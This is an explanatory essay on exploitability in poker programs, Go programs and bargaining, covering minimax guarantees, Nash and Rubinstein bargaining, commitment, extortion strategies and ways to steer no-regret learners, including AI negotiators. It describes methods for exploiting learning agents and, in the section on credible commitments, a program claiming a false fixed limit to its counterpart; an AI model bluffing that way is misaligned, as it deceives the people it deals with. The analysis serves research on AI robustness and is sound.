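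That failure doesn't prove DeepStack is safe. LBR also lost 0.54 per hand to the program without card groups when both used the same few bets, but an exact calculation showed that a worst-case opponent with those bets would win 0.09 per hand. LBR can also miss large weaknesses. It won 4.68 per hand from Hyperborean 2014 when it waited until the third round to use all 56 bet sizes, but only 0.57 when it could use them from the first. LBR tends to bet big as soon as it is ahead, which makes the opponent fold too early or commits LBR's money before it has enough information about the opponent's cards.

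More powerful searches for exploits can also fail for reasons unrelated to the victim's strength. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against a chess program at different stages of its training. They could exploit an early version but not later ones, even though the network was still too weak to beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. They suspect their opponent never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from.

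Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may have flaws that a better search would find. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing poker programs, combines LBR with a second test, closer to the attack on KataGo, that trains an opponent against the program being tested. LBR's failure to exploit DeepStack still matters because this simple method easily beat all four competition programs. DeepStack was both stronger against people and harder to exploit, so its designers did not have to trade one for the other.

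### The cause in poker and in Go

The competition programs had good strategies for simplified versions of poker, but those versions were too different from the real game. Their designers knew what information they had left out, and later programs included it. KataGo misjudges rings of stones even though it sees the whole board and trains under the real rules, so its developers can't fix the problem by restoring missing information.

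DeepStack also relies on a neural network, so deep learning does not always leave a weakness that a simple attack can find. The network's training may explain why LBR failed, though nobody has tested this. Timbers and colleagues guess that their copy of AlphaZero lost at Go because it had seen the kind of position it lost in only at the start of self-play training and had since forgotten how to judge it. DeepStack's main networks learned from 11 million random poker situations, including many that good players would rarely reach, with correct values that a solver calculated or closely estimated. Self-play alone does not necessarily leave a program exploitable, since Cepheus was trained with CFR, which is a form of self-play. But CFR could cover every decision in limit hold'em, whereas KataGo learns from a tiny share of possible Go positions.

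### Recent poker programs and language models

Near-equilibrium programs are hard to exploit, but they often win less than they could from weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a program designed to win more by adapting to the opponent's play over many hands. This can make a program exploitable again, because an opponent could deliberately play some hands badly to mislead it.

Researchers have also used language models to play poker. *SpinGPT* (2025) trained a small model to imitate professional play, then trained it further on hands from a poker solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning improved a model's style of reasoning but was not enough for accurate game-theoretic play. A version that uses external tools performed better. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models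 can play at expert level without training or solvers.

Dai and colleagues judged their models by game results and written reasoning, neither of which measures how badly the models could lose in the worst case. The competition programs of 2016 also had good game results. LBR could in principle test a language model, since it requires only how often the model would take each action with each possible hand. But even with just two bet sizes, LBR can require about 2,650 times as much computation as playing an ordinary hand, which would be a lot for a model that reasons at length before every move.

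## Why equilibrium play protects a poker player but not a bargainer

Cepheus is hard to exploit because it plays very close to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees much less in bargaining, where both sides can gain or lose together, so developers can't protect a bargaining program the same way, however much computing power they have.

### The guarantee in a zero-sum game

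In rock-paper-scissors, a player can announce the equilibrium strategy in advance and still lose nothing on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*, where both may choose at random. The theorem states that

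max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

On the left side of the equation, the first player fixes a strategy and the second picks the reply that leaves the first player with the least. On the right side, the second player fixes a strategy and the first picks the best reply. Both sides equal the value of the game, *v*. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, read the equation as two guarantees: the first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* against any opponent, and the second has one that holds any opponent to at most *v*.

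Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, write exploitability as a formula, in which the last term is the strategy's payoff against its worst-case opponent:

exploitability of *x* = *v* − min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*).

For the earlier player who chooses rock half the time, this gives 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

To see why an equilibrium strategy scores zero, suppose that *x*\* and *y*\* form an equilibrium. Since *y*\* is a best response to *x*\*, and the second player's gain is the first player's loss, no other opponent can make *x*\* earn less than it earns against *y*\*. Since *x*\* is also a best response to *y*\*, no other strategy can earn more against *y*\*. The most the first player can guarantee is therefore what *x*\* earns against *y*\*, so this amount is the value of the game, *v*. It is also the worst-case payoff of *x*\*, so the difference between the two is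 zero.

A game's value can be a loss for one of the players. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, the player who acts first can do no better against a perfect opponent than lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A player who alternates between the two seats can guarantee at least a tie on average (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018, *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*).

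A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but a player doesn't need to know which one the opponent is following. Suppose the first player follows one equilibrium and the second follows another. The first player's strategy earns at least *v* against anyone, and the second player's strategy holds anyone to *v*, so the result is exactly *v*. Neither player can improve on it, so their pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property "interchangeability" and games that have it "solvable", and noted that two-player zero-sum games always have it.

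*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) reports that different algorithms find different equilibria of the same zero-sum game. Which one a player uses affects results only when the opponent deviates from equilibrium play. Even then, the difference in robustness between two of the equilibria was small, at 0.0181 in Kuhn poker and less than half that in simpler games.

### Dividing 100

Both properties fail in a simple bargaining game that goes back to Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two players have 100 to divide. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. The table gives the payoffs for three possible demands, with the first player's payoff first.

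| | Second player demands 30 | Second player demands 50 | Second player demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player demands 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **First player demands 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **First player demands 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If one player demands 70, the other's best response is to demand 30, since it would get nothing if it asked for more and less than 30 if it asked for less. Demanding 70 is also the best response to 30. The same holds for every other pair of demands that adds up to 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, so every efficient split is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all 100 and get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only its own demand.

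Demanding 50 is an equilibrium strategy, but it earns nothing against a demand of 70. Equilibria are not interchangeable either. If each player follows the equilibrium that gives it 70, the demands add up to 140 and both get nothing. If each follows the equilibrium that gives it 30, they leave 40 unclaimed.

A player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does, is zero here. If the opponent demands 100, any positive demand earns nothing, and a demand of zero earns zero anyway, so a player can be sure only of the payoff from no deal. In the bicycle example, where the buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept no less than $600, the buyer can guarantee only that it won't lose money, by refusing any price above $1,000. If a shop sells the same bicycle for $850, the buyer can guarantee a gain of $150 by buying it there, but that guarantee doesn't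 depend on how well the buyer bargains.

Assos and colleagues note that general-sum games have no single value to put into the exploitability formula. If the security level were used instead, every demand would score 0 − 0 = 0, so a player who always asks for 1 would count as no more exploitable than one who asks for 50.

Bargaining also differs from poker in that the worst-case opponent hurts itself. In poker, the opponent who makes a player lose the most also wins the most. In bargaining, the worst opponent for a player who demands 50 is one who demands more than 50 and gets nothing, when it could have had 50. An opponent who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to do this in a single game against a fixed demand. It may have a reason if it can commit to a high demand before the other side chooses. The Stackelberg value measures what it can get by committing first.

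The problem can arise even when both players want exactly the same thing. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, two players each choose between two options. Both gain 1 if their choices match, and both lose 10 if they don't. Players who follow different equilibria therefore lose 10 each. The safest strategy is to toss a coin, which loses 4.5 on average whatever the other player does.

Real negotiators can keep talking after making incompatible opening demands, but talking helps only if they can agree on which equilibrium to choose. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) defines a bargaining problem as one in which the parties prefer different efficient and stable outcomes and may all end up worse off if they fail to agree. The paper modifies the board game Diplomacy so that countries gain from disarming. In a simplified version, two countries border the same neutral province.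 Either could take the province in an efficient equilibrium, and each prefers to be the one that takes it.

### Theories that pick one split

Game theorists have tried to show that rational bargainers would agree on one particular split. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences fully. He measured each party's gain relative to no deal and imposed three conditions on the outcome. No other deal can be better for both parties. In a symmetric situation, both must gain equally. And if the parties would choose a deal from a large set of options, they must still choose it when some of the others are removed.

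From these conditions, Nash proved that the parties choose the deal with the highest product of their gains. The units of each party's gain are arbitrary, so he first rescaled them to make both gains equal 1 at that deal. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could give a product above 1. Nash then added imaginary deals to make the set symmetric, keeping the sum of the gains at 2 or less. In this larger set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). Removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the choice.

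For the bicycle, the product is (*p* − 600)(1,000 − *p*). It is 200 × 200 = 40,000 at a price of 800, but only 350 × 50 = 17,500 at 950. When both parties value each extra dollar equally, as they do here, the product is largest at the price that gives them the same profit.

Nash's 1953 paper also derives a solution from the demand game, and Duman and Trockel trace to it the "Nash program" of deriving such solutions from models of how people negotiate. The trick is to make the players slightly unsure how much they can divide. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that demands adding up to *s* are compatible, falling smoothly as *s* rises. A player who demands *d* expects *d* × *h*(*s*), which is highest when

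*d* = −*h*(*s*)/*h*′(*s*),

where *h*′(*s*) is the slope of *h*. The right-hand side depends only on the total, so both players must demand the same amount. The player with the larger demand has more to lose if the deal fails, and therefore has a stronger reason to back down. When the uncertainty is small, each demands about 50. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also gets an even split from the risk of a breakdown. In his model, each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always makes failure more likely. A player who dislikes risk more gets a smaller share.

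Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, lets the parties take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. He looks for a perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose that waiting a day reduces a gain to a fraction *δ<sub>S</sub>* of its worth for the seller and *δ<sub>B</sub>* for the buyer. Let *S* be the seller's share when the seller makes the offer, and *B* the buyer's share when the buyer does. A buyer who rejects an offer can expect *B* tomorrow, which is worth *δ<sub>B</sub>B* today, so the seller offers exactly that and keeps *S* = 1 − *δ<sub>B</sub>B*. The same reasoning for the buyer's offer gives *B* = 1 − *δ<sub>S</sub>S*. Together these give

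*S* = (1 − *δ<sub>B</sub>*)/(1 − *δ<sub>S</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>*).

If *δ<sub>S</sub>* is 0.99 and *δ<sub>B</sub>* is 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92% of the surplus. The bicycle sells at once for about $967. If each party instead pays a fixed sum per round, and the party who offers first pays less, that party gets the whole surplus, however small the difference.

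To use this solution, the parties have to know each other's patience. A seller who wrongly thinks the buyer is in a hurry will ask for 967, and a buyer who is just as patient as the seller will refuse. Whether there is only one solution also depends on what happens while they disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* studies negotiations in which the parties keep playing another game until they reach a deal, as a union and an employer might when deciding each day whether to strike or lock workers out. If the parties are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, including some with long and costly delays, even though both are fully rational and no information is hidden.

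These theories predict what two players will do if both fit the assumptions. They don't give either player a strategy that is safe against an opponent who doesn't fit them. An agent that follows Nash's solution and insists on half the surplus gets nothing if its opponent insists on 70%.

### What it means to exploit a bargainer

Without a value to compare with, "exploited" could mean that a bargainer

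- accepted terms worse than no deal (a losing deal);
- earned less than the best available reply to the other side would have earned (a missed gain);
- received a small part of the surplus (a small share).

Suppose the bicycle buyer leaves on a cycling holiday on Saturday morning, while the seller can wait for weeks. On Friday evening they agree on $990, so the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $390. The buyer's share is small, but the buyer is still better off than without a bicycle, and if the seller would never have gone below $990, the buyer could not have done better with any other reply.

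In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analyse a more extreme case, in which two agents divide a known surplus but keep their deadlines private. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent with that deadline gives up the whole surplus. An offer to share would suggest that the agent making it has an early deadline, so the recipient would do better to wait. The agent who concedes gets nothing despite making no mistake. A small share is therefore poor evidence of a blind spot, since it may only reflect a weak position.

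Missed gains are closer to what happened to KataGo, which had winning moves available and didn't play them. But to find one, researchers need to know what the other side would have done. If the seller in the Friday deal would have accepted 900, the buyer missed a gain of 90, but the price and the conversation might look the same if the seller would have refused. When the seller is a program, researchers can restore it to an earlier point and try another reply, which they can't do with a person.

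If every missed gain counted as exploitation, almost everyone would be exploited. A buyer who pays 700 to a seller who would have taken 601 misses a gain of 99, but had no way of knowing the seller's limit. Equilibrium players miss gains in zero-sum games too, since they often win less than they could from weak opponents. A fair test compares the bargainer's choices with the best choices it could have made given what it knew.

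| What happened | Losing deal? | Missed gain? | Small share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 1,050 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer pays 990; seller would never have taken less | No | No | Yes |
| Buyer pays 990; seller would have taken 900 if asked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer pays 700; seller would have taken 601 | No | Only in hindsight | No |

A losing deal is the clearest failure, but it can be hard to identify. If the seller hides a crack in the frame, the buyer may expect to gain by paying 900 for the bicycle when it is worth only 500. The other side may also be able to worsen the outcome of not agreeing. Nash assumed in his 1950 paper that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but he allowed threats in his 1953 paper. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries under an existing contract unless the customer accepts a higher price on a new one. Accepting may be better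 for the customer than losing the deliveries but still leave it worse off than before the talks began. Whether this is a losing deal depends on whether it is compared with the customer's position before or after the threat.

### Rules that protect a bargainer

Some negotiations have rules that give a player a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponents do. One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bicycle is worth 1,000 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 900, any bid above 900 wins the bicycle for 900, so bidding 1,000 gains as much as any other winning bid. If the highest rival bid is 1,050, winning would cost 1,050, a loss of 50, and a bid of 1,000 avoids it. Bidding 1,000 is therefore always a best response, and the bidder doesn't need to predict what rivals will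 bid.

Bidding honestly protects the bidder from deals that lose money and, given the rivals' bids, from missed gains. It does not guarantee a share of the surplus, because a rival may bid 999. The protection also depends on someone enforcing the rules. A seller who can slip in a false bid of 990 gets nearly the whole surplus from an honest bidder.

Two parties can get similar protection if an outsider sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. At a price of 800, the buyer and the seller each do best by accepting if they would gain and refusing if they wouldn't, and no message can improve on that. However, some good deals fail, as they do when a buyer's agent always refuses to pay more than 800. Sandholm and Vulkan also propose rules for their deadline problem under which dominant strategies lead to the equilibrium outcome. So the guarantee is missing from open-ended haggling, but not from every way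 of making a deal.

### More than two players

The equilibrium guarantee fails even in a zero-sum game once there is a third player. Ganzfried and colleagues show this by taking any two-player general-sum game and adding a dummy player who makes no decisions. The dummy's payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff, so all the payoffs add up to zero. The first two players face the same choices as before. In the demand game, they can still both demand 70 and get nothing.

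An equilibrium strategy may still do well without the worst-case guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, a game that has infinitely many equilibria and in which their program had no such guarantee. Its opponents were ten programs from a class project. Some used neural networks, and others followed fixed rules or built models of their opponents. Across all the matches, the equilibrium program won about 281,000 chips and the runner-up about 254,000. The researchers caution that they tested only one game, and the student programs may not have been searching for the equilibrium program's weaknesses.

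### A missing target for training

The third premise of the argument for transfer is that bargaining lacks the features that should have made Go programs robust. For open-ended haggling, the premise is correct about equilibrium play. Developers of haggling programs mainly lose a target for training. In a two-player zero-sum game, developers know the lowest possible exploitability is zero and have methods that provably approach it. One is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Cloud and colleagues recount a 1951 proof that the exploitability of both players' average strategies then falls to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's average strategy spirals in towards playing each sign a third of the time.

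In the demand game, fictitious play can settle on any efficient split. If two copies of a program start with demands of 70 and 30, each demand is already the best response to the other, so neither changes. They divide the full 100 in every round, which looks like perfect bargaining. But two programs that learned to demand 70 in separate pairs get nothing when they meet. The proof that counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Cepheus, converges also doesn't cover general-sum games or games with more than two players. According to Ganzfried and colleagues, the method came close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but failed to do so in three-player Leduc, a slightly larger game.

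*Student of Games* (2021) presents one learning algorithm for games as different as Go and poker, but for this reason it considers only two-player zero-sum games. The paper describes the guarantee as "less meaningful" in other games and says it is unclear how effective equilibrium strategies would be there.

But the lack of a guarantee does not show that AI negotiators have blind spots. A player who demands 50 against an opponent who demands 70 may have judged the situation well and met someone with a different idea of a fair split. Even where a guarantee exists, it protects a program only if the program has learned something close to the unexploitable strategy. Go has such a strategy, but KataGo hadn't learned it, so it was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Since KataGo had no such protection in practice, the lack of one in bargaining is a weak reason to expect negotiators to do worse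 than KataGo did.

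## How an opponent can gain from a bargainer that makes no mistake

Suppose two players have 100 to divide. The first demands 99, and the second can only take the remaining 1 or refuse, in which case both get nothing. If the second player cares only about its own payoff, it should accept. The first player then gets 99% of the surplus without needing any bargaining skill, even though the second hasn't agreed to a losing deal or missed a gain.

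The bargainer in this example judges its position correctly, unlike KataGo, which lost to the ring attack because it misjudged the position. The bargainer still does badly because the opponent has left it only poor replies.

### Committing to a demand

The economist Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the bicycle example, the seller will accept $600 and the buyer will pay up to $1,000. If the seller demands $996, the buyer may suspect a bluff, since the seller would rather sell for $900 than not sell. But if the buyer knows that the seller has given up the ability to accept less than $996, the buyer can only choose between gaining $4 and gaining nothing. The seller gets $396 of the $400 surplus by having fewer options than an ordinary seller.

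The Stackelberg value is what a player earns by committing to a strategy first when the other player then makes its best response. When two players divide 100 in whole units, it is at least 99. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, note that the Stackelberg value is never lower than what the committed player would earn in an equilibrium, and is often higher. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem makes the two values equal, so a player can't exploit its opponent this way.

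### Bully

In a repeated game, a player can commit to an action without announcing it, by repeating it every round until the other side adapts. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied this with programs that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. One of their strategies, Bully, finds the action that would bring it the most reward if the other player made its best response, and plays that action every round.

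Littman and Stone tested Bully in the game of Chicken, in which each player either gives way or holds firm. If both give way, they get 3 each, and if both hold firm, they get 1 each. If only one holds firm, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. Bully always holds firm, so a Q-learner facing it learns to give way, which earns 1.5 instead of 1. According to their slides for AT&T Labs, Bully averaged 3.4 against the Q-learners, which averaged between 2.4 and 2.9 against each other. Their advice for this game is "Feign stupidity!", because the other player has to adapt to a player who can't learn.

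Later researchers looked for more profitable ways to exploit the same weakness. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) treat the Q-learner's estimates as a system that an opponent can steer. An opponent who knows the learning method can plan its moves based on how each one will change those estimates.

Bully does badly when no single action puts useful pressure on the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Bully always defects in this game, so the Q-learner learns to defect too, and Bully averages only 1.2. To do better, a player has to reward the other side for cooperating.

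### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) presents strategies that keep most of the benefit for the player using them. Each player can be sure of about 1 per round by defecting. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

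The strategy only has to remember the last round. This table gives one version with a factor of 3.

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
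| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If the extortioner has just cooperated and has a 22/26 chance of cooperating again, the change is 22/26 − 1 = −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever.

With these probabilities, each change is proportional to the extortioner's payoff above 1 minus three times the opponent's payoff above 1. This difference is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 when both cooperate, −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 when only the extortioner cooperates, and 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 when only the opponent does. Since the changes average zero, the difference must also average zero, so the extortioner's average payoff above 1 is three times the opponent's.

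Now suppose the opponent always cooperates, and let *q* be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. The extortioner cooperates with probability 22/26 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, so

*q* = (22/26)*q* + (7/26)(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 7/11. The opponent earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 per round. The extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

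The opponent can't raise its score by cooperating less. If it cooperates at random in half the rounds, it earns 1.52 and the extortioner earns 2.56. If it never cooperates, both earn 1. Press and Dyson conclude that an "evolutionary" player, one that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score, does best by giving in.

### How people respond to extortion

People often don't give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate, with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The others were generous, meaning that they also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the student.

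The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But they earned only 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, while the generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9.

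Some students may not have had time to learn that they would earn the most by cooperating fully. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this is the main explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Other experiments got different results. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played longer games and knew they were playing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. People may see less point in punishing a program, or may expect it not to change its behaviour. If so, refusing unfair offers may protect people less when they bargain with software than with each other.

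Extortion also works better for players with other advantages. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one member could have a partner replaced. Members with this power who practised extortion earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

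### What learning rules can guarantee

An AI negotiator that deals with the same opponent many times might learn from the results. Researchers have worked out how much an opponent can gain against a learner, for various learning rules, usually assuming that the opponent knows the rule and the learner's payoffs.

The most common standard for such a rule is no-regret. A learner has no regret if, over a long game, it earns on average almost as much as it would have by playing its best single action in every round against the same opponent moves. A stricter standard, no-swap-regret, applies to each of the learner's actions separately. For every action the learner played, switching to a different action in all the rounds where it played that one must not have earned it much more.

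Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can get almost the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that is always matched or beaten by a combination of others. The opponent only has to keep playing roughly the strategy it would commit to if it moved first, and the learner will find the best response. If the learner also has no swap regret, the opponent can't get more than this per round in the long run. The same limit applies to ordinary no-regret learners if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions.

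In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) calls a learning rule manipulable if in some game an opponent can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value. Many popular rules are manipulable because they are mean-based, which means they nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem using a game like this one, in which the opponent's payoff is listed first.

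| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

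Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the best record, starting with Left. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and earns nothing. By then Left has a record of +50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The opponent then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. After 50 more rounds, Left's record has fallen to 0, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its record is −450 and takes the remaining 450 rounds to catch up. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round instead of 0.

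The learner ends with a total of 0. Playing Right or Middle throughout would also have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have lost 450, so the learner has no regret by the ordinary standard. It does have regret by the swap standard, because it could have earned 450 by playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner effectively starts a new record when it changes actions, so it would soon have switched from Right to Middle.

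Braverman and co-authors had found the same weakness in 2018 in a setting closer to bargaining, where a seller repeatedly offers an item to one buyer. Suppose bicycles cost a dealer $600 each, and the most the buyer will pay in each round is equally likely to be anywhere from $600 to $1,000. The surplus averages $200 per round. The best fixed price is $800, which sells half the time and earns the dealer an average of $100 per round. Against a mean-based buyer, however, the dealer can earn close to the full $200 by changing the terms of sale over time. Assos and colleagues write that the seller's gains can come arbitrarily close to the total surplus.

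The opponent needs a lot of information to do any of this. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has no method for reaching the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. Such an opponent can still succeed if it knows enough about how the learner updates its behaviour. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that even the basic guarantee fails against two or more learners, because the learners may settle into a pattern with each other that is bad for the opponent. The best exploit may also be hard to calculate. Assos and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always get as close as desired to the best exploit of a learner that plays the action with the best record.

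These theorems are about precisely defined learning rules, so they apply to a language model only if its behaviour meets one of those definitions. Training on text doesn't guarantee this.

### Why this limit is little comfort to a bargainer

A developer could respond to these results by choosing a no-swap-regret rule. This would be a good defence in poker, because the Stackelberg value of a two-player zero-sum game equals the value of the game. In the long run, the opponent would get no more than it could against an equilibrium strategy.

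In bargaining, the Stackelberg value can be nearly the whole surplus. Suppose two bargainers split 100 in each round, and the learner either demands 50 or accepts whatever the opponent leaves. If the opponent always demands 99, the learner earns 0 by demanding 50 and 1 by accepting. Over enough rounds, every no-regret learner will accept nearly all the time, including every no-swap-regret learner. The stricter no-swap-regret rule prevents the opponent from getting more than the Stackelberg value, but here that value is 99, so the learner can still be left with about 1 per round.

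An opponent that always demands 99 is weak in the sense that matters for the argument for transfer, because it would get nothing from a counterpart that insists on half. Yet it gets nearly everything from one that learns to respond well. This supports the argument's conclusion without relying on its fourth premise, that AI negotiators share the cause of the Go programs' weakness. But we can therefore learn little about this kind of exploitation from the Go results. KataGo's developers could hope to reduce its weakness by making it judge rings better, whereas a negotiator that gets better at finding the best response will give in more reliably to a committed opponent.

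The process can be slow, however, because the learner loses little by refusing. One common no-regret rule is exponential weights, which makes an action more likely as its total payoff rises. Suppose a learner using this rule has the same two choices, starts out equally likely to pick either, and uses Hartline's formula to set its learning speed for a game of 10,000 rounds. Against a constant demand of 99, it still refuses about 16% of the time at the end of the game, and the opponent averages 68 per round. Against a constant demand of 75, it accepts 90% of the time after about 530 rounds, and the opponent averages almost 74. Demanding more can therefore earn the opponent less, unless the game is very long.

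Private information also protects the learner. In the example where buyers' limits varied, the dealer earned only half the average surplus by committing to a price, because it didn't know each buyer's limit. The buyer kept a quarter, and the other quarter was lost in failed sales. If the dealer had known each limit, it could have taken nearly everything. But hidden limits also complicate the defence against manipulation. Hartline notes that in games with private information, no-swap-regret is not enough to hold the opponent to the Stackelberg value, so learners need to meet a stricter standard.

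A good alternative deal is a simpler protection. If a shop sells the same bicycle for $850, even a fully committed seller can gain only $250, instead of $400.

### When a commitment is credible

A demand for 99 works in a single negotiation only if the other side believes that a refusal will end the talks. If the player making the demand would accept 60 after a refusal, the threat to end the talks is empty, and Rubinstein's model rules out such threats.

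Someone can make a threat believable by giving up the power to settle for less. A company might send a representative who has no authority to go above a certain price, or it might have so many other customers watching that one concession would cost it more than a lost sale. Software seems well suited to this, since its owner can write a limit into ordinary code that no argument in the conversation can change. But the counterpart normally sees only the messages, and a program can send "My system can't accept less than 996" whether or not it is true. The commitment works only if the counterpart can check it, for example through access to the code or a history of refusing lower offers.

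A learner responds to results, so an opponent can influence it without being believed. But the opponent gets nothing in each round the learner refuses. Suppose the opponent could get 50 in every round by agreeing to an even split, but demands 99 instead, and the learner refuses every time until it gives in for good. The opponent comes out ahead only if the learner gives in before about 49% of the rounds have passed. Many negotiations over a bill or a used bicycle happen only once, so an opponent can't teach an AI negotiator this way unless it meets the same one again and the negotiator remembers.

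The second player can also try to commit first. If the bicycle buyer has already committed to paying no more than 800, and the seller knows this, the seller's best response is to sell for 800. The students who refused to cooperate with extortioners did something similar, though nobody had planned it. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies that can lead an extortioner to cooperate fairly. This kind of defence works only if the extortioner can adapt, and otherwise both sides lose.

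### When both sides commit

Two players who each demand 99 get nothing. Similarly, two Bullies in Chicken hold firm every round and get 1 each, less than a player gets by giving way. Two extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma also end up with 1 each, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. Hilbe and colleagues note that this makes a population of extortioners unstable, because more cooperative strategies can move in and take over.

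Deciding whether to commit is itself a game. Suppose two players are dividing 100, and each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 99 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each, and if only one commits, the other accepts 1.

| | Second player commits | Second player stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First player commits** | 0, 0 | 99, 1 |
| **First player stays flexible** | 1, 99 | 50, 50 |

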